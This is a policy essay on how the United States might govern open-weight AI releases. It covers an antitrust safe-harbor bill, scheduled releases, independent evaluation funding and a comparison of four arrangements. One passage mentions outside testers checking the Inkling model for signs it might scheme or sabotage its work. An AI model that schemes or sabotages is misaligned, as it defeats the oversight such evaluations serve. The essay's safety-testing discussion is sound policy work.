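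In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would let companies share information about a list of serious risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the theft of models by China. Companies could also agree to delay a release if they first told the Justice Department which risk worried them. To rely on this protection in court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk.

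The bill contains no duty to publish weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes adding one. Companies that claimed the protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish theirs irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next release. Regular American releases would also lower prices, because any company with servers can offer an open-weight model and must compete with other companies offering it.

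Developers have moved towards Chinese models. 林 (2026), in *抗衡中國開源AI影響力 美國擬推「安全港」促模型穩定釋出*, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. But these figures can't show that a predictable schedule attracted developers. The Manhattan Institute itself says that Chinese models are popular largely because of their price, and a cheap American model might do just as well without a schedule.

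This exchange offers the universities very little. They already publish their work, and they have few competitors to make agreements with. The exchange also provides no money, so the government would still need a separate programme to fund and test their model. The company behind the second model planned to publish its weights anyway. Any extra open models would have to come from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed and have more reason to want the protection.

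If the private developer joined, an independent evaluator would test its model in April and May, and a bad result would postpone the release. The public would get the weights but not necessarily the data. Taxpayers would spend little if the company paid for the evaluation, ideally through a central fund that assigned evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment.

The schedule creates a problem if the company model fails its evaluation in May. If missing the June date means losing antitrust protection, the company will press the evaluator to change the result. If there is no penalty, a company could keep failing evaluations, publish nothing and stay protected. The contract would therefore need to provide for a substitute when a model fails.

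Under one proposal, from *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), large laboratories would have to publish small "analog" models, which are scaled-down versions of their largest models, trained in a similar way and distilled from them. Researchers could study an analog to learn about the larger model that the laboratory held back. Evaluators would still have to test the analog, since it might inherit some of the larger model's dangerous abilities. A small model would also do less than a large one to win customers back from Qwen.

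The bill could also help government testers. A company that gave officials 90 days for their review would fall behind rivals that gave only 30. Just Security suggests that companies could agree that they would all offer more time, which antitrust law may now prevent.

The Trump administration is unconvinced by the companies' requests for an exemption. It called one of them "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies had asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Under the narrower Senate bill, the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies couldn't prove their purpose, or if it was likely to increase the overall risk.

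But the bill would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that three companies had agreed to wait. Its explicit warning against price-fixing and dividing up markets covers shared information but not agreed delays. The Manhattan Institute's exchange would partly make up for this by giving competitors a capable model to build on. That works only if the model is recent, because the big companies would give up almost nothing by releasing a two-year-old model each year.

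### Open by default, with better tests

The last arrangement lets developers decide whether to publish weights. A writer in the Washington Examiner argues that the government should fund independent cybersecurity research but shouldn't require Americans to get federal permission before publishing weights. Microsoft and the other companies behind the July open letter add that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, which gives public funding a purpose beyond competing with China.

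Public money would pay for tests as well as for models and data, because good tests are also a public good. Suppose a new hacking test costs $3 million to write and is worth $20 million to the hospitals, banks and officials who use the results. If its maker can collect only a tenth of that value, the maker would lose $1 million and so won't write the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026) use the same reasoning in *The Benchmark Ceiling* to show why private groups spend too little on evaluation.

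They also explain why somebody has to keep paying. In their model, a test score *s* is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where *q* is the AI model's true ability and *ξ* is a bias, for instance because a developer trained on the questions. The last term is random error *ε* divided by *B*, the test's validity, which measures how well its questions still separate the best models from each other. If *B* falls by half, the random error doubles and its variance quadruples. Validity falls as models improve, because a question that every good model answers correctly no longer separates them. CAISI's maths contests have already lost most of their validity in this way.

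The replacement questions have to be harder, and few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang looked at what more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial professionals earned from AI work on the platform micro1. The extra pay for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. That is consistent with a shortage, though micro1 makes money by supplying such experts, and pay doesn't measure a test's value to the public.

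Esposito and Zhang propose a publicly funded institute, legally protected from the companies it tests. It would keep its current questions secret but publish who writes them, how it checks for leaks and when it retires a test. The equations make this reasoning clear but don't prove it, because Esposito and Zhang assume from the start that published questions lose their value faster and that open procedures make tests better. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked weaker on CAISI's tests than on those the company selected, which offers some support for their argument. The institute would be a lot like CAISI with more money and independence. Even people who oppose all restrictions on weights therefore have a reason to fund public testing.

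The university model does best under this arrangement. The government pays for the training, the data and the tests, and the universities publish the test results alongside everything else. Only the universities can delay the release, unless the funder's contract allows it to do so too.

The private developer would decide what to test and whether to wait before releasing a model. The release of Inkling shows how well that can go. Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside groups early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its work. The company also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, found them no more dangerous than models people could already download, and then published the weights.

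Thinking Machines chose its own testers and made the decision alone, but judging by RAND's review, it did more than almost any other developer of open weights in 2025 or early 2026. But its reasoning depended on Inkling being less capable than the leading models. The invented company model is more capable than any model people can download, so the same comparison would count against publishing it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach must change as its models get closer to the frontier, and that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should pause a release.

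A less careful developer could read a bad test result on 31 May and publish the model the next morning. Supporters of openness reply that a similar foreign model would soon arrive anyway, and that defenders would use the new one too. This reply is more than enough for the university model but weaker for the company model, because "soon" might mean four months, long enough for many hospitals to finish their repairs.

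### Comparing the arrangements

The public gets the full university model under all four arrangements, provided somebody funds it. The arrangements differ mainly in how they treat the few models that are more capable than any that people can already download.

| | NTIA's plan | Openness by risk | Antitrust exchange | Open by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Limited only if officials have a response ready and the power to use it | Best protection, unless restricted weights leak | Protection from participants' models, but the schedule adds pressure to publish | Depends on each developer |
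| Foreign releases | Officials measure them and warn defenders | Outside the rules unless other countries adopt them | American models compete with them | American models compete with them, and a public institute can test them |
| Public cost | Testing, research grants and some subsidies | Testing and enforcement; developers pay for controlled access | Low, if companies pay for evaluations | Highest, since the state pays for models, data and tests |
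| Independence of testers | Depends on how well the agency resists political pressure | Public institutes test, but companies will lobby over thresholds | Depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators | Good for the public institute, but companies can ignore it |
| Benefit to research | Nearly all weights stay available | Approved access to the strongest models | More weights, but not necessarily data | Weights, code and data from public projects |

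None of the four can stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Esposito and Zhang argue that companies will try harder to influence a test when more depends on the score. If a result can delay a $300 million model, its developer will care a great deal about which tasks count and who marks them. A test that only informs buyers attracts less lobbying, but it offers less protection because it can't delay a release. A government that lets evaluators delay releases therefore has to spend more to keep them independent.

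Most of these ideas can work together. A research agency could pay for modest models, on condition that the developers publish the weights, code and data. A separate evaluator could run a short screening test on every large model before release and compare the result with that of the best downloadable model. It would fully test only models that were clearly ahead. The next steps would come from NTIA's prepared files, and a public institute would keep the tests up to date.

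The university model would pass the screening in a few days, but the company model would need a full evaluation. At CAISI's pace with GLM-5.2, testing that began in early May would finish before 1 June. If the evaluators confirmed the four successes in ten, the company could offer a monitored service in June and publish the weights on 1 September. Organisations that need three months for repairs would then have time to make them, if they received the warning and a way to find their weaknesses by 1 June. NIST's plan for eight evaluations a year might be enough, since few models would be more capable than any already available to download.

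The delay should have a fixed limit and end early if somebody else publishes an equally capable model, because it would then protect hardly anyone. The evaluator would also need the legal power to impose the delay. In the United States, that would almost certainly take an act of Congress. Without one, the arrangement would depend on the company agreeing to wait.
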